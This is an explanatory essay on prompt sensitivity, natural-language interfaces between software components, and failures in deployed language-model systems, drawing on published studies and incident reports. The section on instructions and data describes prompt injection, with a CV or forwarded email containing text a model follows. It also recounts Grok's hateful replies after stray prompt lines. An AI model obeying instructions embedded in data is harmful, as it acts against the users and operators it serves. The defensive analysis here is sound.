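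Wording can account for half of the variance even when it affects very few questions. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 questions right and gets the other five right in half of their versions. Its average accuracy is 97.5 percent, so the total variance is 0.975 × 0.025 ≈ 0.024. Each of the five unstable questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 over all 100 questions. Wording therefore accounts for about 51 percent of the total variance.

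*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that paraphrasing had little effect on average in recent models. The models had to choose what to deal with first in situations such as a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolor both getting wet in the rain. The researchers measured how often a model put the person or animal first, even though the object was likely to be harmed more. They had another model reword the prompts, then compared the originals with the 262 rewordings that passed a check.

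The rate fell by 3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1 point for Kimi K3, and rose by 2 points for GLM 5.3 Flash. The 95 percent confidence intervals for all three changes included zero, though the interval for GLM went as high as 9 points. The rate changed most for Jev 1.13, which returns a structured choice instead of text, falling from 79 to 73 percent. These are averages, so they don't show how many individual decisions changed.

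*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that rewording school science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. But Navarro Carranza thinks some errors came from the scoring, which accepted only a letter. The small model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes added or left out information. The tested models may also have seen the original questions in training and remembered the answers.

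Most of the disagreement seems to come from what each study changed and how it scored the results. A careful paraphrase usually has little effect on a recent model's average accuracy if the scoring accepts any correct answer, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Typos and unusual separators lower accuracy more. The largest reported gaps are between the best and worst of many formats, so they are weak evidence about the effect of changing one word. Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable, and few of these studies report how often that happens.

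### Training models to ignore the wording

Sadrieh looked at this question by question, using several templates that people had written for each test. For each question, the local span is the difference between the model's score with the best template for that question and its score with the worst. The global span is the same difference for whole templates, after averaging over all the questions. The measure of interest is

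1 − (global span / average local span)

This measure is 0 percent if one template is best for every question and another is worst for every question, and close to 100 percent if the best template depends almost entirely on the question. It averaged 54 percent across 11 tests and four models, so the template that is best on average will still be the wrong one for many questions.

One remedy is to train the model on several wordings of each example. When Sadrieh did this with Llama 3.2 1B, for 57 percent of the weights, at least one wording would have increased the weight and another would have decreased it. Averaging these conflicting changes, as ordinary training does, made the update about a fifth smaller.

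Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, combines the wordings differently:

1. For each wording, it discards the weakest 20 percent of the proposed changes.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes to decide whether the weight should rise or fall.
3. It averages only the changes that agree with that direction.

For example, if three wordings of a prompt yield proposed changes of +6, +5 and −2 to a weight, ordinary training would use the average, +3. Prompt-TIES would drop the −2 and use the average of the other two, +5.5.

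The method roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question on two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. It gave no such advantage on two models with 8 billion parameters, perhaps because Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights in these, not the whole network. The gap between the best and worst templates hardly changed for any of the models. Consistent answers can also be wrong, and on one question that Sadrieh inspected, the trained model gave the same wrong answer in every template.

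Mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but it didn't reliably make the answers more consistent. Similarly, Su and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples with randomly chosen separators made it no less sensitive to the choice of separator.

### Prompts with several authors

The sensitivity described so far is in a single component. It becomes an interaction when different people or programs write different parts of the prompt, as they usually do in a deployed system.

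Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' complaints by urgency. Its engineers write the instructions, and the customer writes the complaint. A search program adds passages from the legal department's refund policy, and another program adds recent orders. Software joins all of this and the earlier messages into one text, and nothing checks the parts against one another as a compiler would check data types. Because of the model's attention layers, each part can affect how the model reads the others, which resembles proximity on Perrow's list. If the legal department starts separating its rules with "#" signs instead of line breaks, the model might follow the engineers' instructions differently, even though those instructions haven't changed.

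Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of entries and asked it to look one up. Its accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the character between the entries. The attention score for the right entry was 25 percent higher with line breaks than with spaces, which suggests that separators affect how well the model finds information elsewhere in the prompt. Instructions can change this effect. When the researchers added a line naming the separator, Qwen2.5 7B's average score on MMLU rose from 50 to 64 percent.

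Irrelevant text can also make a model's answers worse. Alkaeed cites a 2024 study by Bolton and colleagues in which distracting sentences lowered performance on medical questions by 20 percent for Llama 2 7B and 38 percent for a Mistral model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable.

Romanou and colleagues tested for interactions more directly by making changes both singly and in pairs on one model, Qwen3 8B. Combining changes generally reduced accuracy further, and some pairs lowered it by up to about 45 percent, far more than single changes did. The order of the changes also affected the result. But the researchers applied both changes to the same exam question rather than to text from different authors.

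In a test closer to a real conversation, Li and colleagues asked models separately about the risk to the person or animal and the risk to the object, then asked which to deal with first. In some conversations, they edited the model's earlier answers so that these no longer showed which risk was greater, but left the facts and the final question unchanged. With the edited answers, one model, dots3-note-prev, chose the object at greater risk 82 percent of the time instead of 97 percent. Qwen3.5 27B showed no clear change.

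In another experiment, a sentence saying that protecting a living being should come before protecting property was inserted into the model's own reasoning. Compared with a neutral sentence of the same length, this made four models 19 to 38 points more likely to put the person or animal first. Reminding the models of the physical facts shifted their choices by at most 5 points. These edits changed the content, so they don't measure prompt sensitivity as such, but they show that a sentence in one part of the text can change how much weight a model gives to facts in another.

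None of these experiments varies the instructions, retrieved text, tool outputs and history both separately and together. Three versions of each of these four parts would make 81 possible prompts. Nine of them, chosen by the method that Kuhn and colleagues used for conventional software, would include every pair of versions from different parts. But passing those nine tests would be little evidence that the system handles a fourth version of any part.

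Conventional programs can be even more sensitive to format. A program that expects commas between values may fail completely if a supplier switches to semicolons. But its documentation normally says which separator to use, so an engineer can convert the file. For language models, the best separator varied with the model and sometimes with the subject of the questions. The company can remove some of the variation by keeping its own instructions and formatting fixed, but it can't control how customers write their complaints. Those complaints may contain damaged words, which hurt both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 more than the other changes did.

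## Natural language as the interface between software components

Conventional programs usually exchange data under rules that a computer can check, but prompts have almost no such rules because any text is a valid prompt. When engineers place language models between ordinary programs, they often replace function calls between components with English sentences, and so lose some of the checks that kept one component's mistakes from affecting another.

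### What a type checker rejects

A value's type is the kind of value it is, such as a number or a date, and it determines what a program can do with that value. A program can multiply two numbers or put a name in capitals, but it can't multiply a name by a date. In languages such as Java and Rust, each function declares the types of its inputs and result, and a type checker compares every call with these declarations before the program runs. It rejects a call that leaves out an input, supplies text where the function needs a number, or uses a field that doesn't exist.

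Programmers can also define their own types. A currency type might allow only the codes USD, EUR and GBP. Order numbers and customer numbers can have separate types, even though both are whole numbers, so that swapping them is an error.

A type check applies to every run of a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. If a team adds a required input to a function, the type checker lists every call that omits it. The checker can't inspect data that will arrive later from another company's program, so engineers write a schema that lists the fields a message must contain and their types. The receiving program checks every message against the schema.

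### One refund, requested in two ways

Suppose a shop's complaints program asks its payments program for a refund. The typed call might be

refund(order = 70412, item = 2, amount = 50.00, currency = USD, approved_by = 117)

In English, the request might be "Please refund the customer $50 for the damaged lamps if they've been returned, as the manager said."

| | Typed call | English sentence |
|---|---|---|
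| Currency | US dollars | US, Canadian or Australian dollars |
| Scope | $50 for item 2 of one order | $50 in total, or $50 for each lamp |
| Condition | None, so the complaints program must check for the return first | "Returned" could mean posted or received, and the reader might overlook the condition |
| Authority | Employee 117, whom the payments program can look up | Any manager, who may have approved this refund or only explained the policy; the customer may even have written the sentence |

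Somebody has to decide what the customer meant before filling in the fields of the typed call, so the decision happens at a known point and every later component receives the same answer. If the sentence passes through three language models instead, each can resolve its ambiguities differently. The typed call can still be wrong, since the amount may be too high or employee 117 may never have approved it.

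### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

In the late 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Supporters thought it would shift work from people to the computer. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is also work, so a badly chosen interface can add work on both sides. Engineers had come to prefer "narrow interfaces" for this reason.

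He mainly argued that formal notation is useful because its few simple rules exclude kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought we find our native languages natural because they make it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious." He also considered it a significant improvement that programming languages had turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers.

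The essay argues from the history of mathematics and reports no experiments. Dijkstra guessed that making a natural-language interface narrow enough to use might take a few thousand years, but language models already write working programs from English descriptions. His argument about nonsense, however, doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. Even a very capable reader couldn't tell from the sentence about the lamps whether the manager had approved the refund.

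### Instructions and data in one channel

A well-designed database program keeps commands and data apart. The programmer writes a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___," and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the customer types only as a name. Many older programs pasted the name into the command, so text typed into the name box could run as a command. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language databases use.

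The developer's instructions and everyone else's text reach a language model as one sequence of tokens. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. A job applicant's CV, for example, might contain a sentence that the model follows as an instruction. Engineers can train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data. These measures make prompt injection rarer, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate it the way engineers can eliminate SQL injection in databases.

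Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Voices and control signals shared a line, so a caller could operate the equipment by whistling. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

A language model can treat text as an instruction even when nobody intended it as one. If a customer forwards an email in which a relative wrote "just cancel the whole order," the model might cancel the order. A typed interface would prevent this unplanned interaction between components, because the contents of a text field can't call the cancellation function.

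Engineers can limit what travels along the pathway. David C recommends using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, and cites a proposal that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under that proposal, a model reading a customer's complaint could look up that customer's orders but not approve a refund.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* (2025) attributes the posts to a change the company made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The change, in code upstream of the language model, accidentally added 11 old instructions to the prompt. The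 cause was independent of the model, and no other service using a Grok model was affected.

Staff noticed the replies in the morning and ran experiments on the instructions to find the ones responsible. They identified three:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
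- It should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

xAI found that these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The company switched the chatbot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change, and deleted the added instructions.

The first mistake was an ordinary fault in conventional code, much like the obsolete code at Knight Capital. The harm came from how the old instructions combined with strangers' posts. An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless if the post is friendly, but it gives the people who write the posts more influence over what the chatbot says. A type checker would not have caught the error, because a prompt with 11 extra lines is still text. xAI normally tests a new model alone and then connected to the chatbot, but its account doesn't explain why those tests failed to prevent this.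 xAI later added more pre-release checks.

This is xAI's own explanation, and it may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and blames Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the chatbot. The new instructions or Musk's efforts could have contributed, but neither rules out the interaction xAI describes.

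### Models that settle on one reading

When an instruction has several possible meanings, we might expect a model to interpret it differently on different attempts. Engineers could then detect an unclear request by sending it several times and comparing the results. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B. They used 378 short programming tasks from a benchmark called MBPP, in versions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. (The gap here is in the description of a task, whereas underspecified training leaves a gap in what the data determine.)

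Each model wrote ten programs for each task. For 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the flawed tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten behaved identically on every test input. Sometimes they all implemented the intended meaning, but in 23 to 55 percent of the flawed tasks they all implemented the same wrong one, compared with 10 to 16 percent of the original tasks.

One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Python's built-in `max` function raises an error on such a list, so the programmer at least learns that the request needs clarifying.

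Ten matching answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model chooses a different reading with probability *p*, the chance that ten attempts all miss it is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰

When *p* is 0.26, this is about 5 percent, so engineers can miss a reading that the model chooses about a quarter of the time. They would need about 300 attempts to be equally confident of catching a reading that it chooses 1 percent of the time.

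Asking for clarification helps only if something prompts the model to ask. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system in which GPT-4.1-mini asked for clarification whenever the programs it wrote for a task behaved differently from one another. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still far below the 75.8 percent it achieved with the original descriptions. For 23 percent of the tasks, all its programs implemented the same wrong reading from the start, so it never asked.

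The rewritten tasks probably overstate the problem, because a contradictory description has no single correct reading but the scoring accepts only the original task's meaning. On another benchmark, HumanEval, the flawed descriptions kept some examples of inputs and outputs, and Claude's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts fell by only 2.7 points. Examples can therefore supply some of the information that a flawed description fails to convey. Still, engineers can't treat agreement between components as proof that a request was clear. Two components that use the same model may misread it in the same way, which would be a common-mode failure.

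### Defects in applications built on language models

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications for integration failures, in which each component works by itself but the combination fails. Each application combined a language model with a database of documents from which the software retrieves passages for the prompt. The study counted a failure only if changing how the components interact could reduce it, without retraining the model or repairing a library.

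They found 546 defects and sorted them into 18 types. Of the 100 applications, 77 had more than three types. The most relevant to interfaces were these:

| Defect | Applications affected |
|---|---|
| Prompts that can exceed the model's length limit | 85 |
| No check on the format of text going into the model | 83 |
| Prompts with unclear context | 77 |
| Model output in a format that the next component can't use | 26 |

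A finance module in the application h2oGPT needed GPT-3's output in JSON. GPT-3 sometimes used a different format, and the module crashed. At other times the JSON was valid but a dollar sign was missing or a time was in the wrong form. Another application, DB-GPT, turned English requests into database queries. When Shao and colleagues gave it 1,534 requests, 24 percent of the queries it produced contained syntax errors. The database rejected these, as a type checker would, but the application showed users only a general error message.

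The study shows that such defects were common, but it has no comparison group, so it does not show that conventional applications have fewer. The researchers also searched every application for each defect type they knew of, which would turn up problems in most software. About 40 percent of the applications were less than a year old in May 2024, and many used models that are now obsolete. Some of the defects are familiar from conventional code, such as a program overwriting a document when another document had the same topic labels. Simple code changes could fix many of the defects.

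### How constrained decoding works

Developers can also make a model's output fit a schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how the main commercial providers do this, with a method called constrained decoding:

1. The developer writes a schema, for example one that requires an order number, an amount and a currency that must be USD, EUR or GBP.
2. Software turns the schema into a grammar, which determines what may come next at each point in the output.
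3. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
4. The software removes the tokens that the grammar doesn't allow and chooses from the rest.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the output is complete.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of step 2. One converts the schema into a text pattern and then into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The other compiles a grammar that marks each token as allowed or forbidden.

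In a typed tool call, a model requests an action in a format defined by a schema. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a description and input types. The model writes the name of a function and values for its inputs. Ordinary code checks these against the schema, runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. The model can then reply in English or request another call. This restores some of the narrowness Dijkstra wanted, because the payments program receives a typed refund request even if the conversation that led to it was in English.

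### What a valid form leaves unchecked

Constrained decoding can produce a wrong answer where there would otherwise have been an error message. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 50 Canadian dollars. When the model reaches the currency field, it gives CAD a probability of 0.90, USD 0.08 and EUR 0.02. The schema doesn't allow CAD, so the software removes it, which raises the probability of USD to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 0.80. The payments program receives a valid request for 50 US dollars. Without the constraint, it would have received CAD and rejected it. The developer can avoid this by adding "other" to the list of currencies, but only after realizing that customers might use a currency that isn't listed.

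In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how much a schema helps three small open models make correct tool calls. A call counted as correct if it named the right function and gave the right inputs.

| Model | Valid form, without schema | Valid form, with schema | Correct call, without schema | Correct call, with schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
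| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

The schema made no difference to the two models that already produced valid calls. Qwen's improvement probably came from calls that had the right content in the wrong form. A schema does not prevent well-formed calls that should not be made, and the models differed more on these. When no available function suited the request, Qwen correctly made no call 91.5 percent of the time, but Mistral did so only 46 percent of the time.

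Larger models also produce output that fits the required format but contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text into a schema. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97 percent of the time, but only 82.5 percent of its values were correct. When three models worked from meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In one meeting, the target market for a product was people aged 15 to 35, but a model entered "25 to 35," which the next program would accept as valid.

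The true error rate is lower than these figures suggest. Singh and colleagues required an exact match, so they marked "United States" wrong when the expected nationality was "American," and marked correct items wrong when they were in a different order. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and newer models may do better.

Enforcing a schema can also affect the model's answers. Verma reports that it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. *ExtractBench* found that providers support only part of the standard schema language, and that on complex schemas their enforcement could produce less valid output than describing the schema in the prompt. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) concludes that the results depend on the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and checking software. The schema is therefore another component that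 can interact with the rest, although it prevents more interactions than it adds if it keeps a customer's free text out of the payments program.

### Tolerance and the Mars Climate Orbiter

The best argument for language interfaces is that they tolerate differences that would stop a conventional program. Suppose a supplier renames the "amount" column "refund_total," leaves out the phone numbers and starts writing dates as "3 March." A rigid parser would stop at the first unfamiliar name, but a language model would probably understand the whole file. Shao and colleagues likewise contrast conventional components, which require strict formats, with language models, which accept many. This tolerance could prevent many accidents, since failures between conventional systems often arise during data exchange.

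But a model may also accept a change that ought to stop the system. If the supplier switches from dollars to cents and renames the column "amount_minor," a parser that expects "amount" will stop, and an engineer will investigate. A model might convert the figure correctly, or it might read 5,000 cents as $5,000. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues measured how often this tolerance prevents a failure and how often it hides one.

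Conventional interfaces can also let through data that the receiving program misinterprets, as the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 shows. The spacecraft fired small thrusters during its flight, and ground software calculated their effect and wrote it to a file for the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that a written specification fixed both the file's format and its units, newton-seconds. The software wrote the values in pound-seconds. Because one pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, the navigation program underestimated the thrusters' effect by that factor.

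For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the files because of errors in their format and in the spacecraft's orientation data. They relied on emails from the contractor to learn when the thrusters had fired, and estimated the effects themselves. By April 1999, the format was correct and the navigators began using the files. Within a week they could tell something was wrong with the figures, but nobody traced it to the units until after the loss. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars. The actual altitude was later estimated at 57 kilometers, well below the minimum of 80 that the spacecraft could survive.

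In most programming languages, a number in pound-seconds has the same type as a number in newton-seconds. Some languages let programmers make the unit part of the type so that a checker can reject mismatched units, but that protection is lost when one organization's program writes plain numbers to a file and another organization's program reads them.

A language model might have parsed the badly formatted files from the start, but it would then have passed on the wrong numbers four months sooner. Getting those numbers earlier might still have helped the navigators, because NASA found that the early problems with the files had delayed their detection of the error.

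## Whether operators can see and understand a failure in time

About five months before the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, its navigators could tell that their figures were wrong, but they never found out why. This bears on the second half of Perrow's definition, which counts an interaction as complex only if people can't see it or can't quickly understand it. We can judge this by asking whether anyone notices a failure, can locate the part or change responsible, and can explain how it caused the harm. The navigators noticed the problem but didn't locate its source. In the 2023 flight-plan failure, NATS's engineers noticed immediately, took hours to locate the plan responsible, and explained the cause later.

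### Failures that raise no alarm

When a conventional program crashes or returns an error code, monitoring software alerts an engineer. Such software usually tracks whether a service responds, how quickly it responds, and how many requests return errors. A language model that gives a wrong answer in fluent English passes all these checks, because the reply arrives on time with a success code. The reply may also fit the schema that the next program requires.

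Engineers can monitor the quality of the answers too, but small declines are hard to tell from chance. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of test questions correctly, and a fault sends 0.8 percent of requests to a server where it answers only 70 percent correctly. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. In a test of *n* questions, the score typically varies by chance by about

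√(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*)

Engineers would need about 140,000 questions to make this variation half the size of the decline. If the fault spread to 16 percent of requests, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points and about 350 questions would be enough.

Conventional programs can also fail silently, as they did in almost all the software-related accidents Leveson knew of. But people can often check a conventional program's output independently. An accountant who suspects an error in a payroll program can recalculate one payslip. Someone who suspects that a model's summaries have got worse has to rely on judgment, and one poor summary is weak evidence because even a model that is working normally sometimes writes one.

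### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the software and settings used to run the models, not to the models themselves.

The first fault was in the routing software, which assigns each request to a server. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. From August 5, the software mistakenly sent ordinary requests to these servers, at first about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16 percent of requests. Follow-up messages usually went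 to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while most got none. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

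The third problem involved the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. Anthropic later traced this to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster, so two steps could rank different tokens first. For example, a token with probability 0.4012 ranks above one with probability 0.4009 at four decimal places, but the two tie at 0.401 when rounded to three.

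In late August, the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug that affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model settings and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after this method and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

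| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| Corrupted tokens | August 25 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. The company had identified the root causes by September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The engineers couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

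Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes," the company wrote (quoted in Willison 2025). If a stray token spoils one line of a calculation and the model corrects it in the next, the final answer is still right, so the test score doesn't change. Anthropic also didn't run its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers used, so it could easily miss a routing error there. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

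Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs caused different symptoms and affected different platforms, producing what the company called "a confusing mix of reports" (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine change to routing made that day.

The workaround hid a deeper bug through an interaction between pieces of conventional code, which could have happened in a system with no neural network. The language model mainly made the faults harder to notice and locate, because it usually still produced plausible text. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters, switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live servers.

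### Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring, despite these changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the programming tool in March and April 2026. In the first, Anthropic deliberately reduced how long the model reasoned by default, then reversed the change after users objected.

The second was a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it deleted that reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, so it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and AI reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and the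 engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3 percent drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

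Users noticed a decline well before the company could explain it. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems.

### Why an identical prompt can give different answers

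Engineers usually start locating a fault by reproducing it. This can be difficult with a language model because the same input can produce different outputs, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always chooses the most probable token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to changes in how busy the server is.

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round the result after each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. With three digits,

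(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first sum, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. In the second, the two small numbers make 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. When there are many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. When there are few, the software splits each sum across several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then adds the partial totals. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the last digits of a result. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

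For the same complete set of requests, the server always gives the same answers. A single user can't see or control the other requests, so to that user the answers seem to vary at random. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical.

The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City."

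Numerical variation can affect a model's accuracy. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* changed the batch size and the number and type of chips used to run a reasoning model with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy varied by up to 9 percent, and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. A tiny rounding difference early in a response could lead the model into a different line of reasoning.

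The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Standard software might divide a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 when it needs four cores, and into a different number of pieces when it needs more or fewer. The corrected version always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the corrected version took 55, or 42 with further improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same kind of fix to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

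This is an interaction in Perrow's sense, since one customer's traffic can make an unplanned change to another customer's answer. It again combines conventional code with a learned component. Rounding affects ordinary numerical programs too, but often changes only the last digit of the output. In a language model, the same rounding difference can change a word, and then the answer.

### How much of a network researchers can explain

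Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have recently become more optimistic. For years, most researchers thought that a typical neuron (one of the units in a network's layers) in a language model mixed several unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpreting networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken.

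A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as "poles." In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used a different model and cruder tools. He warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak responses are included and what counts as a single job.

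Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

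Someone who understands most of a model's neurons individually is still far from understanding how it produced an answer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, found that a model could predict text almost as well using only a small share of its neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest, so fully explaining one token in the largest model would involve far more neurons.

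Interpretability methods can also produce false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis appeared to detect a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

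### Whether this helps during an incident

The faults in August 2025 were outside the network, so knowing what its neurons do would have helped little. The engineers needed to know which server had handled each request, and with which settings and code version. They could have sent the same prompt to a good server and a bad one and looked for the first step at which the numbers differed, without knowing what any neuron means.

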